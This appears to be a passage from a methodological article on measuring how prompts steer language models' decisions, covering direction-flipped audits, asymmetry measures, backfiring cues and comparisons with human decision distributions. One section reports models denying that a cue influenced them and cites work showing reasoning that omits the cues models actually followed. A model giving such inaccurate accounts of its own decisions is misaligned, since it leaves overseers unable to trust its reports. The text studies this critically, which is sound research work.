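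The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. They favoured the sure amount when it was in the currency people had picked, and the effect was about as strong in the second experiment as in the first. GPT-4o wrote in every run that people preferred that currency. A model that weighed the evidence would have been influenced only in the first experiment.

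The prompt's wording makes this conclusion less certain, because both versions began by saying that the currencies are equal "but people tend to treat them differently". A reader who then learns that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas might reasonably take this as a clumsy illustration of a preference the writer has already announced. Yechiam and Tarabeih did not give the prompt to human participants, so it isn't clear how many people would have interpreted it the same way.

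The models copied other people's choices less when doing so meant giving up more money. In the first currency experiment, the effect of the preferred currency on choosing the sure option was 37.5 percentage points when the sure amount was 10, the same as the lottery's average payout. The effect fell to 17 points when the sure amount was 5, half the lottery's average payout, so both other people's choices and the money affected the models' decisions.

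#### Asking about all the tosses together

Yechiam and Tarabeih tried having GPT-4o consider related decisions together, a remedy that psychologists use with people. They repeated the coin-toss experiment but asked for all six answers at once instead of one after another. The two reports now led to different decisions only on the lose-6 toss, where playing and refusing pay the same on average. Presenting the losses together may have made it easier for the model to compare each one with the gain.

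They tested this only on GPT-4o, so it may not protect other models. Researchers who want the examples to have an effect should test them with cases presented the same way as in the application, because a set of examples that steers a model well when it gets one toss at a time may do almost nothing when the application submits the whole list.

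## Testing both directions

A prompt can change a model's decisions in the intended direction for an unintended reason. Suppose a model accepts the lose-5 toss in 60% of runs, and a prompt describing a cautious investor lowers this to 20%. The description may have made the model cautious, but perhaps mentioning any investor would have lowered the rate. To find out, the researcher also needs to test a prompt describing a bold investor.

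*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) reports this reaction in GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, which was asked to save either a group of young people or a group of old people. Answering without reasoning, the model saved the old group 42% of the time. That rate fell to 11% when the user expressed a preference for saving young people, but it also fell, to 26%, when the user preferred to save old people. An auditor who had tested only the first preference would have concluded that the model does what users want.

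A test in which every hint is misleading also gives the best score to a model that never changes its answer. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, therefore gave nine mostly older models both helpful and misleading hints, such as a claim that experts favour a particular answer. GPT-4o changed 6.4% of its correct factual answers after a misleading hint and corrected 20.9% of its wrong ones after a helpful hint. The ratio of helpful to harmful changes averaged 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones.

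Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad. But the models' original moral answers matched the answer key only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. If a model's answers are unrelated to the key, both kinds of hint push it away from its own answer, so one would expect a ratio near 1 anyway.

### Three conditions

The remedy is to run every case in three conditions: the baseline, a prompt that pushes towards option A, and a matched prompt that pushes towards option B. The two matched prompts can be instructions or mirrored sets of examples. Everything else stays the same, including the wordings of the task, the order of the options and the model's settings. Mixing the three conditions in one session is also sensible, in case the provider updates the model between runs.

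The table shows three imaginary models that respond identically to the cautious prompt.

| Model | Baseline | Cautious prompt | Bold prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves both ways | 60% | 20% | 90% |
| Moves only towards caution | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Becomes more cautious with either prompt | 60% | 20% | 40% |

In the last row, the bold prompt backfires, meaning that it shifts the model in the opposite direction to the one intended.

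### Percentage points and log-odds

The simplest measure of steerability is the change in the choice rate, in percentage points. In the first row, the cautious prompt changes the rate by 40 points and the bold prompt changes it by 30, so the model looks easier to steer towards caution.

Alternatively, steerability can be measured by the change in log-odds. The baseline odds of accepting are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The cautious prompt divides these odds by 6, to 0.25, and the bold prompt multiplies them by 6, to 9. Both prompts therefore shift the log-odds by the same amount, ln 6 or about 1.79, so the model is equally steerable in both directions on this measure.

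In an extreme real case reported by Blandfort and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2, a 2025 model, answered questions about scenes with one young and one old person, such as who had acted responsibly. The text gave no clue to the answer. Without steering or reasoning, the model chose one of the groups 47% of the time. Adding a sentence saying that a helpful and thoughtful assistant would favour the other group cut this to 2%. The same sentence with the groups swapped raised it to 95%.

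$$\ln\frac{0.47}{0.53} = -0.12 \qquad \ln\frac{0.02}{0.98} = -3.89 \qquad \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94$$

The shift down to 2% is 45 points, and the shift up to 95% is 48 points. In log-odds, the downward shift is larger, at about 3.8 compared with about 3.1, because 2% is closer to 0% than 95% is to 100%. One sentence divided the odds by about 43, and the other multiplied them by about 21.

Percentage points are better for describing consequences, since they show how many decisions changed, while log-odds are better for comparing models with different baselines. When there are only two possible answers and the temperature is 1, the log-odds are the difference between the scores the model gives the two answers. A prompt that adds 1 to that difference raises a rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 95% only to 98%.

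That argument applies most directly to a single question. DeepSeek's 47% is an average over 125 questions. A model could reach it by being undecided on every question, or by firmly choosing one answer on about half of them and the opposite answer on the rest. The log-odds of the average are the same in both cases, but a prompt would need a much stronger effect to change the firm answers.

#### Counts near zero

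If a model never accepts a toss, its odds are zero and the logarithm doesn't exist. Blandfort and colleagues use a standard correction that adds half a run to each count. For *k* acceptances in *n* runs, the log-odds become

$$L = \ln\frac{k + 0.5}{n - k + 0.5}$$

With the correction, zero acceptances in 100 runs give log-odds of −5.30, but zero in 8 runs give only −2.83. The size of a shift therefore depends on the number of runs, so researchers should compare extreme results only when they come from the same number of runs. Results near 0% or 100% acceptance also depend on very few replies. Going from 1 acceptance to 2 in 100 runs changes the log-odds by 0.52, compared with 0.04 for going from 50 to 51.

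### What asymmetry measures

Asymmetry is the difference in steerability between the two directions. Let *L*<sub>0</sub> be the log-odds of accepting at baseline, *L*<sub>c</sub> with the cautious prompt and *L*<sub>b</sub> with the bold one. The bold prompt's steerability is *L*<sub>b</sub> − *L*<sub>0</sub> and the cautious prompt's is *L*<sub>0</sub> − *L*<sub>c</sub>, so

$$\text{asymmetry} = (L_b - L_0) - (L_0 - L_c) = L_b + L_c - 2L_0$$

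For the three imaginary models, this gives 0, −1.79 and −2.60. Negative values mean that the model moves more easily towards caution.

Half of the asymmetry is the average of the two steered results minus the baseline. This is the shift that both prompts produce regardless of their direction. The formula gives the same result whether the model resists boldness or becomes more careful whenever a prompt mentions investors. Only a control prompt that mentions an investor without recommending anything can separate the two explanations.

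Errors in the baseline count double in the formula. With 100 runs per condition and rates near 50%, asymmetry has a standard error of 0.49, so a value below about 1 could be due to chance. For a fixed total number of runs, the estimate is most precise when the baseline gets twice as many runs as each steered prompt.

Blandfort and colleagues sometimes divide asymmetry by the combined size of the two shifts, plus 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero. This gives a score between −1 and 1 that is easy to compare across models, but it doesn't show how much a model's behaviour shifts. A model that shifts by 0.1 in one direction and not at all in the other scores 0.91, even though its behaviour has barely changed.

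### Room to move

An older measure treats the baseline differently. In Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, the system prompt lists principles typical of a trait, such as agreeableness, or of its opposite. The model then says whether it would make various other statements. The steerability index compares the distribution of its answers with the two most extreme distributions possible:

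$$\gamma^{+} = \frac{W(p,\hat{p}^{+}) - W(p_k^{+},\hat{p}^{+})}{W(\hat{p}^{+},\hat{p}^{-})}$$

Here *p* is the baseline, *p*<sub>k</sub><sup>+</sup> is the result with *k* principles in the prompt, and the two distributions with hats are the positive and negative extremes. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

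On the lose-5 toss, rejecting counts as 0 and accepting as 1. A model that accepts 60% of the time is 0.4 away from always accepting, because 40% of the probability has to move a distance of 1. If the bold prompt raises acceptance to 90%, the remaining distance is 0.1. The two extremes are 1 apart, so the index is (0.4 − 0.1)/1 = 0.3. With two options, the index equals the shift in percentage points divided by 100. On a graded scale, it also depends on how far the answers move, so moving probability from 1 to 5 counts four times as much as moving the same amount from 4 to 5.

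The index divides by the whole range, not by the room left in the chosen direction. A model that accepts 90% of the time can score at most 0.1 upwards but up to 0.9 downwards. Miehling and colleagues found that six models, mostly small ones from 2024, were usually easier to steer in the negative direction. With one principle in the prompt, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.22 upwards and 0.56 downwards. To move down by 0.56, a model must start at 0.56 or higher, which leaves at most 0.44 above it. Llama 3 8B therefore covered at least half of the available room in each direction, and its baseline may explain much of the asymmetry.

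The investor survey in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* has the same problem. The aggressive prompts raised the risk-tolerance score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 16.5 points, and the cautious ones lowered it by 10.9. The model's neutral score was only 12.6 points above the minimum, so the cautious prompts could have lowered it by at most another 1.7 points.

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of measure can reverse which direction looks easier to steer. They gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, political personas at three strengths and placed their answers on a map with scales from 0 to 100. The most extreme economically right-wing persona moved the models 52.0 points on average, compared with 37.8 for the left-wing one. But the models ended closer to the left-wing extreme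 (7.9 points away) than to the right-wing one (11.5), because six of the seven started on the left and had further to move to reach the right. A study of how far a prompt can change a model should therefore report the distance moved, while anyone who needs the model to reach a particular position should report how close it came.

The strength of the prompts matters too. In five of the seven models, the most extreme left-wing persona gave less left-wing economic answers than the second most extreme one. Chen and colleagues found that the probability of a safe investment jumped suddenly as they asked for more and more risk aversion, even in GPT-5.5. If the cautious prompt is strong enough to trigger a jump but the bold prompt is slightly too weak, the model will look highly asymmetric at that strength and perhaps symmetric at the next, so it is worth testing at least two or three strengths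 in each direction.

### A direction-flipped audit

The audit by Blandfort and colleagues is a large test of the three-condition design. It covers DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, which date from late 2024 to late 2025. It tests most of them both with and without reasoning.

The models worked on three benchmarks:

- In the triage task, they chose which of two groups to save from death. The groups had between 1 and 10 members and differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness.
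- BBQ, an existing test of social bias, asks which of two people fits a description when the text doesn't settle it. The audit used its questions on age and income and removed the answer "unknown".
- DailyDilemmas contains everyday conflicts, such as whether to play an important match with an injury. Here the cues favoured a value, such as courage, rather than one of the options.

The researchers tried seven kinds of cue, each in two versions that favoured opposite sides. This table shows their effects on the triage task. The last column is the share of statistically significant shifts that went the wrong way.

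| Cue | What it adds to the prompt | Average shift | Backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Three choices that save the favoured group although it is smaller | 21.1 points | 9.0% |
| Role-play | The model is a member of the favoured group | 18.8 points | 5.0% |
| Virtue appeal | A helpful and thoughtful assistant would favour this group | 16.2 points | 31.4% |
| Emotional appeal | The user would be happy if the model favoured this group | 15.6 points | 8.1% |
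| User preference | The user would prefer to save this group | 15.6 points | 10.1% |
| Survey | People in a recent survey preferred to save this group | 10.7 points | 30.9% |
| Weak evidence | The user has heard that people tend to prefer this group | 6.7 points | 37.5% |

The researchers also ran the baselines a second time for the models without reasoning, to find out how much of this was chance. The difference between the two runs was far smaller than the effect of the cues.

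| Result | Triage | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift from a cue | 15.0 points | 17.7 points | 12.3 points |
| Average drift between two baseline runs | 1.1 points | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Neutral baselines with significant asymmetry | 44.4% | 39.3% | 8.8% |
| The same after correction for many tests | 43.0% | 28.6% | 3.4% |
| Significant shifts that backfired | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

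#### Asymmetry behind a neutral baseline

A baseline counts as neutral here if the model's choice rate doesn't differ detectably from 50%. All of these cases would pass an ordinary bias test. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning saved men and women about equally often at baseline. Telling it it was male changed nothing, but after being told it was female, it saved women 99% of the time.

At the usual 5% threshold, 135 tests of neutral triage conditions would produce about 7 false alarms even if every model were symmetric. The audit found 60 asymmetries. Blandfort and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks *m* results from smallest to largest p-value and finds the largest rank *k* at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × *k*/*m*. It keeps that result and every result before it, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the kept results to about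 5%. After the correction, 58 of the 60 triage asymmetries remained significant.

The evidence from the other benchmarks is weaker. On DailyDilemmas, 13 of 147 conditions were significant, when chance alone could produce 7, and only 5 remained significant after correction. The BBQ figure comes from 28 conditions, of which 11 were significant and 8 remained so after correction. All seven cues share a baseline, so those 28 conditions probably represent only four combinations of model and question set. An error in one baseline would affect seven results, and the correction does not fix that. The "about 40%" figure is therefore well supported for the triage task but only a rough estimate for BBQ.

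Asymmetry is sometimes acceptable. On BBQ questions about negative traits, the models were much easier to steer away from the stereotype about low-income people than further into it. They picked the low-income person 68% of the time at baseline, 71% with cues favouring that answer, and 49% with cues favouring the high-income person. The baseline explained at most 17% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry.

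#### Backfires

Backfires were concentrated in a few models. Judging from the model-by-model figures, GPT-5.2 produced about six in seven of the backfires on BBQ and two in five of those on triage, where Grok and Llama without reasoning produced most of the rest. DeepSeek almost never backfired. The 17.7% rate is therefore a poor prediction for any particular model.

On triage, attempts to move a model away from its preferred group backfired in 26% of significant cases, twice as often as attempts to push it further towards that group. A prompt meant to correct a bias can therefore make it worse.

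The models' written reasoning suggests that overcorrection is one cause of the backfires. In many triage backfires, the model discusses fairness and then goes too far, for instance by saving 9 Nigerians instead of 10 Americans to avoid favouring Americans. This explanation fits BBQ less well. The researchers classified DeepSeek's reasoning in 196 individual BBQ answers that went against the cue, and only about 5% mainly concerned discrimination or resisting influence.

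In a small pilot with GPT-5.2, notes about an office's past practice backfired, one of them by 78 percentage points. The model had to choose which queue of visa applicants to process first. Without a note, it picked applicants affiliated with a church over those affiliated with an Islamic centre 89% of the time. A note that the office had typically prioritised the church group cut this to 11%, while a note that it had typically prioritised the Islamic centre's group raised it to 98%.

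### Control sentences and rewordings

A cue about old people could change the answer simply by mentioning them. Blandfort and colleagues tested this on three models by replacing four of the cues with sentences that had the same grammar but were irrelevant to the decision. For example, they replaced the survey about whom to save with one about which group listens to more jazz.

For most models, the relevant cues had more than twice the effect of the irrelevant ones. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning, whose log-odds shifted by an average of 1.63 with the survey about saving people and 2.94 with the one about jazz. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, the jazz survey had almost as large an effect (0.67) as the relevant one (0.83), so much of its response to surveys may have little to do with their content.

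Nonsense in a prompt can change a model's decisions. When the prompt ended with false arithmetic, GPT-5.2's preference for saving poor people fell by about 11 points, even with reasoning switched on. The same line had no significant effect on DeepSeek. Without a control like this, a researcher could see an 11-point shift and wrongly conclude that an instruction had worked.

The researchers also rewrote the user-preference cue in ten ways, with changes such as capital letters, typos and the passive voice. GPT-5.2 chose young people 57% of the time at baseline and between 63% and 78% when the user wanted to save old people, so this cue backfired in every version. The same cue had a less consistent effect on Grok, which chose young people 90% of the time at baseline. Its rate rose slightly in five of the eleven versions, counting the original, and fell in the other six, once to 73%. These changes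 in wording are very superficial, and the effect could well vary more between instructions that have the same meaning but different sentence structures.

Reversing the question, as in the baseline, is also a useful control here. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that the verdict, the answer word and its printed position all change together in a yes-or-no question, so a researcher should test both members of the opposed pair with each form of the question.

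### What reasoning changed

Reasoning made some cues weaker and others much stronger. On triage, it reduced the effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by an average of 65%. On BBQ, it reduced the effect of these cues by between 5% and 26%. The effect of examples, measured in log-odds, more than tripled on both tasks, rising by 223% on triage and 251% on BBQ.

This may be because the models, in their reasoning, often treat a user's wishes as irrelevant to a moral choice but treat examples as clues to a hidden rule of the task. Treating examples as clues resembles the Bayesian account, in which each example is evidence about who is choosing.

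The comparison with one-sentence cues is uneven, though. On triage, each of the three examples shows someone saving a smaller group, which contradicts the rule reasoning models nearly always follow at baseline. Some models wrongly concluded that they should save fewer people.

Refusals also distort the results for examples. Qwen3 with reasoning gave no valid answer in 61% of triage trials when the examples favoured rich people, compared with 15% when they favoured poor people. The audit discards invalid answers, so the choice rate for examples favouring rich people describes fewer than 40% of those trials. If the model mostly refused when it disagreed with the examples, the measured effect is too large.

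### Noticing a cue and denying its effect

After some of the choices, Blandfort and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, both run without reasoning, whether the prompt contained an attempt to influence them and whether it had worked. Of the 5,200 replies from conditions where the cue significantly backfired, 78% correctly identified the cue and said that it had made no difference.

Many of the denials may be true, although the researchers describe them as inconsistent with what the models do. The replies come from all the trials in a condition, including those where the cue didn't change the answer. When GPT-5.2's rate of saving old people fell from 42% to 26%, the net change was 16 answers in every 100. If few other changes cancelled each other out, more than 80 answers would have been the same without the cue, and a denial would have been accurate for each of those.

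On BBQ, GPT-5.2 reported being influenced in 79% of trials from conditions where it had followed the cue, but in only 25% of trials from conditions where it had moved against the cue (backfire). It seems to detect influence mainly when the result matches the cue. DeepSeek reported influence in 92% of its backfire trials, but there were only 100 of them.

A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable substitute for these questions. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) shows that open models often follow a cue without writing that they decided to. Comparing choice rates across the three conditions avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself.

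### From forced choices to real use

The audit measures choices between two options, and the options affect the result. On the BBQ questions in the audit, the best answer is usually "unknown", which the researchers had to remove to create an opposed pair. A model that would always have answered "unknown" must then pick a person, and a weak cue may be enough to determine which one. Bućan and colleagues saw a related effect on their five-point scale, where the models gave neutral answers 38% of the time at baseline but only 2% with the most extreme left-wing persona. Some of the movement may therefore come from models with no firm position adopting one when prompted, rather than changing a position they already had.

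For this reason, Blandfort and colleagues describe the audit as a test of choice behaviour, not a measurement of values. A large shift shows that a sentence changed the answer, but not that the model held a value before the sentence or acquired one after it. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, by Slama, Souly and colleagues, examines the separate question of whether preferences measured in tests predict what a model does elsewhere, using five leading models.

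It is also hard to infer from an audit how often such shifts happen in practice. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with each set ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Charged liberal questions pulled its models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Yet from a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias.

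The two results are compatible, because most people don't ask ChatGPT charged political questions. The low figure is an average over all traffic, so it is a poor guide to the risk for someone who does ask one. The test is also weakened because the charged questions on each side differ in more than their direction. One asks why "we" are funding "racist border militarization", and its conservative counterpart asks why the military isn't making the borders safer. A stricter test would change only the side that each question favours. To estimate the effect on actual users, a researcher would then have to weight the results by how often people write prompts like these.

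## Comparing the steered model with human decisions

A prompt can shift a model's decisions in the intended direction without making them resemble human decisions. Comparing averages is a poor check because two sets of decisions can have the same average but otherwise differ greatly. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for a population has to find out how precisely the human data describe that population, then compare the whole distribution of the model's decisions with the human one.

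### What the human data have to provide

Human percentages describe the people who took part, so the evidence is stronger when several teams have repeated an experiment with different people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) uses human data from a project in which research groups at several sites repeated well-known experiments on inventory, auctions and supply chains.

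The task also has to be the same for people and models. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate the participants' web page and the model's prompt from a single file, so the instructions and answer options match. They have converted 258 experiments this way.

Prompts adapted by hand can easily contain errors. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a shopkeeper buys items for $1 and sells them for $2, and daily demand is the sum of three dice. Their prompt warns that anyone who orders more than 18 items is "bound to lose money". This is false, since a shopkeeper who orders 19 and sells 12 still makes $5. If the human participants did not read the same warning, it alone could have narrowed the range of the model's orders.

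Stakes are harder to match because a researcher can only tell a model to maximise its profit, and the model may follow that instruction more literally than a paid participant would.

The size of the human sample limits how close a fit is worth seeking. Among the 326 consistent car buyers, 47% accepted the lose-5 toss, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Two random halves of this group would differ in acceptance rate by about 4 points on average. A model within 4 points of the human rate is therefore about as close to the sample as one half is to the other, and further tuning would mostly fit noise.

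Wu and colleagues used random halves of the human sample in this way to judge 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. They measured the distance between two answer distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. In the text experiments, the two halves were 0.05 apart on average, while the best models were 0.10 from the human answers and random guessing was 0.28 from them.

They also compared average answers using *R*², the squared correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match. Half a sample gives noisier averages than a whole one, so they used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the correlation *r* for the full sample:

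$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}$$

For example, if the two halves correlate at 0.90, the corrected full-sample figure is about 0.95. After this correction, the human *R*² on text was 0.93, compared with 0.59 for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Random halves of a study's participants come from the same recruitment, so they agree more closely than two separate studies would. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new averages matched the old ones with an *R*² of 0.84, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's matched them with an *R*² of 0.62. For claims about people in general, agreement with a new sample is a fairer ceiling than agreement between random halves.

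### Disagreement between people and inconsistency within them

Suppose four people each make two offers in the dictator game, and the eight offers are 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 dollars. Each person might have a fixed idea of what is fair and make the same offer twice. Or two people might offer 6 once and 9 once, while the other two offer 7 once and 8 once. The distribution of offers is the same in both cases, but in the second case everyone averages 7.50 dollars, so all the variation comes from people changing their minds between offers.

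The variance of all the offers splits into these two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance of people's averages} + \text{average variance within a person}$$

The total is 1.25 for both groups, but it comes entirely from the first term if people repeat their answers and entirely from the second if they change their minds. A researcher can separate the terms only if people answer the same question more than once or answer related questions that reveal contradictions, as the six coin tosses did.

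Repeated runs of one prompt don't capture differences between people. They capture only what Brousse and Radpour call noise around a single judgment. A model could therefore be as inconsistent as a typical person and still give answers that vary much less than a crowd's.

### Measuring the distance

A steered model that offered 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 8 would have the same average as the eight human offers above, 7.50, but a variance of 0.25 instead of 1.25. Four common measures quantify the difference between the two sets of offers. In the formulas, *p* is the share of people who make a given offer, and *q* is the share of model runs that do. *F* and *G* are the cumulative shares of people and model runs, respectively, that offer a given amount or less.

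Total variation is the share of offers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other:

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

People make each of the four offers 25% of the time, while the model makes two of them 50% of the time each and never makes the other two. Each of the four shares is off by 0.25, and total variation is half the sum of these differences, or 0.5.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the cumulative shares:

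$$KS = \max_x |F(x) - G(x)|$$

A quarter of the people offer $6 or less and the model never does, so the gap at $6 is 0.25. The gap between the shares offering $7 or less is 0, and for $8 or less it is 0.25 again. The distance is the largest of these gaps, 0.25.

The Wasserstein distance, which also appeared in the steerability index, adds up the gaps along the whole scale. For whole-dollar offers it is

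$$W = \sum_x |F(x) - G(x)|$$

This gives 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.5, meaning that the offers have to move by 50 cents on average.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the model's shares predict the human answers:

$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The model never offers $6, although a quarter of the people do, so the formula for the divergence from human to model divides by zero and the result is infinite. The divergence from model to human is only ln 2, or about 0.69.

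Two more imaginary models show how these measures can mislead.

| Offers | Mean | Variance | Total variation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Wasserstein | KL from human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 7.5 | 1.25 | | | | |
| Narrow: 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | infinite |
| Wild: 2, 2, 7, 7, 8, 8, 13, 13 | 7.5 | 15.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | infinite |
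| Generous: 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

Total variation doesn't distinguish the narrow model from the wild one, because it gives the same score to an offer of $2 instead of $6 as to an offer of $7 instead of $6. It is therefore unsuitable for amounts but fine for options with no order, such as a choice between three jobs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance doesn't distinguish the two models here either, because it measures the height of the largest gap but not how far along the scale the gap extends.

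The Wasserstein distance does detect the wild model. But it gives the narrow and generous models the same score, although the narrow model's offers vary too little and the generous model's offers are too high. It also depends on the units, so the same offers measured in cents would score 50, and it is meaningless for options that have no order.

KL divergence is useful when missing a rare answer would be a serious failure. Researchers often add a small count to every option to avoid an infinite divergence, but the result then depends on the size of that count and on the number of runs. For example, adding half an offer to each of the four amounts gives the narrow model a divergence of 0.51 with 8 offers and 1.52 with 80 offers in the same proportions.

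None of the four shows whether the model varies too little or too much, so it makes sense to report the mean and standard deviation as well.

### Three ways to obtain the model's distribution

A researcher can read the model's answer probabilities, count its answers over repeated runs, or ask it to state what share of people would choose each option. The probabilities and counts should agree when the model replies with a single letter. On World Values Survey questions, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports that they closely match and that the probabilities take much less computation to obtain.

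The percentages a model states can be very different from the probabilities it gives each answer when asked to choose. Meister and colleagues told models from 2023 and 2024 how often a biased coin landed on heads, then asked them to simulate a flip. The models' probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the odds in the prompt, but the models came much closer when they stated the percentages or wrote out 30 flips in one reply.

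They found the same ranking on survey questions about politics, values and books, where the models had to answer as a particular group. The table gives the average total variation distance between the models' answers and the group's real answers, so lower is better.

| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated shares | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| Thirty answers in one reply | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Answer probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |

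The answer probabilities were less accurate than giving every option an equal share, which requires no knowledge of the group and would have scored 0.363. Some of the error in the middle row is unavoidable, because even 30 random draws from the correct distribution would have scored 0.115.

The stated shares were less impressive when compared with human guesses. On the two question sets that people also tried, people scored 0.250 when guessing how a group had answered, and GPT-4 scored 0.204. Meister and colleagues do not find this encouraging, because people are known to be poor at guessing the opinions of their political opponents.

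The gap between stated and sampled distributions persists in newer models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Wu and colleagues report a median distance from the human answers of 0.11 with stated shares and 0.29 with ten repeated runs. The second figure is about as far off as random guessing, though using only ten runs inflates it somewhat. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a similar contrast for travel destinations. Repeatedly asking for one destination gave nearly the same answer each time, while a single request for a distribution produced about 35 destinations.

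These methods measure different things. Wu and colleagues' prompt for stated shares asks the model to estimate how a group would respond rather than answer as one participant, so the result is a forecast about people. That forecast could help someone plan a survey, but an investor who wants to know how often a steered agent will take a bet would need to observe the agent's own choices.

Meister and colleagues suggest creating simulated participants by passing the stated shares to a random number generator. That would reproduce the shares for one question, but if the generator drew each answer separately, the participants would contradict themselves from one question to the next, much like the model that decided each coin toss afresh.

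### Sellers in an auction

*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) shows in detail that a prompt can move the average decision without widening the spread. Participants sold an item in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The seller sets a reserve price between 0 and 100. If only one bid exceeds it, the winner pays the reserve price, and if none does, the item goes unsold. Each seller played 60 rounds with 1, 4, 7 or 10 bidders and saw the profit after every round.

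The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2024 and early 2025. Feng and colleagues created 40 agents per model and gave each one the age, gender, race and field of study of a real participant.

| Seller | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 32.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 34.1 |
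| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |

Even with forty different profiles, the models' asking prices varied far less than people's. GPT-4o's spread of 11.7 overstates how much its agents differed from one another, because they asked for about 2 when there was one bidder and 20 or more when there were several. People kept raising their price as the number of bidders grew, reaching nearly 40 with ten bidders, while the models' prices levelled off between 20 and 26.

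Feng and colleagues describe the models as converging on rational, profit-maximising behaviour. I think this goes too far. In standard auction theory, the best reserve price *r* doesn't depend on the number of bidders. It satisfies

$$r = \frac{1 - F(r)}{f(r)}$$

where *F*(*r*) is the probability that a bidder values the item at *r* or less and *f* is the corresponding density. For the two value distributions in the experiment, this gives about 42 and 63, far above the average price of any model. With one bidder and the lower of the two distributions, a price of 2 earns about 1.5 on average, while a price of 42 earns 10.5. The models still earned slightly more than people, probably because a low price costs little when there are many bidders, whereas some people set prices so high that they lost the sale. The models' decisions were consistent, but they weren't optimal.

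#### Risk instructions

Instructing the models to seek risk raised their prices, while instructing them to avoid it left prices close to the baseline. Prices within each condition remained tightly clustered, as one would expect if every agent receives the same instruction and responds to it in the same way.

#### Continuing a person's record

Feng and colleagues then gave each agent a record of the first 30 rounds of a real person's auctions, including the prices, bids and profits, and let it play the other 30. They compared its prices with the person's own. The average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was about 0.62 without a record and fell to 0.31 when the prompt told the agent to copy the person's behaviour as closely as possible. When the prompt told the agent to maximise profit and use the record only for reference, the distance was about 0.40, and it was no lower when the prompt also explained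 the optimal strategy. The record therefore influenced the agents even when the prompt gave them a reason to ignore it.

Even a perfect imitator would score about 0.2 on this measure on average, not zero, because two sets of 30 random draws from the same continuous distribution differ by about that much. The score of 0.31 is therefore only about 0.1 above what a perfect imitator would average.

The variety of prices remained low, though. Feng and colleagues measured it by entropy:

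$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A seller who uses four prices equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. Three quarters of the people were above that level, and the most varied exceeded 4 bits. Agents without a person's record to copy rarely exceeded 1.2 bits. Copying a record roughly doubled their entropy, but no version approached the top of the human range. Giving each agent a different person's record can restore differences between people. The entropy figures describe individual sellers, so the variation still missing was largely within each person.

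The results were similar in a second task, in which a newspaper seller decides how many copies to order before knowing the demand. The models' orders clustered near the optimum. Both risk instructions worked as intended, and copying a person's record again gave the most human-like results but did not reproduce the full variety of human orders.

### Right effects, wrong distributions

Most behavioural experiments test whether a change in conditions shifts people's decisions. A model can reproduce that shift without matching the distribution of people's decisions. Zhang and colleagues ran nine operations-management experiments on eleven models from 2022 to 2024. They counted an experiment as reproduced if the model's decisions shifted in the same direction as people's, with a p-value below 0.01.

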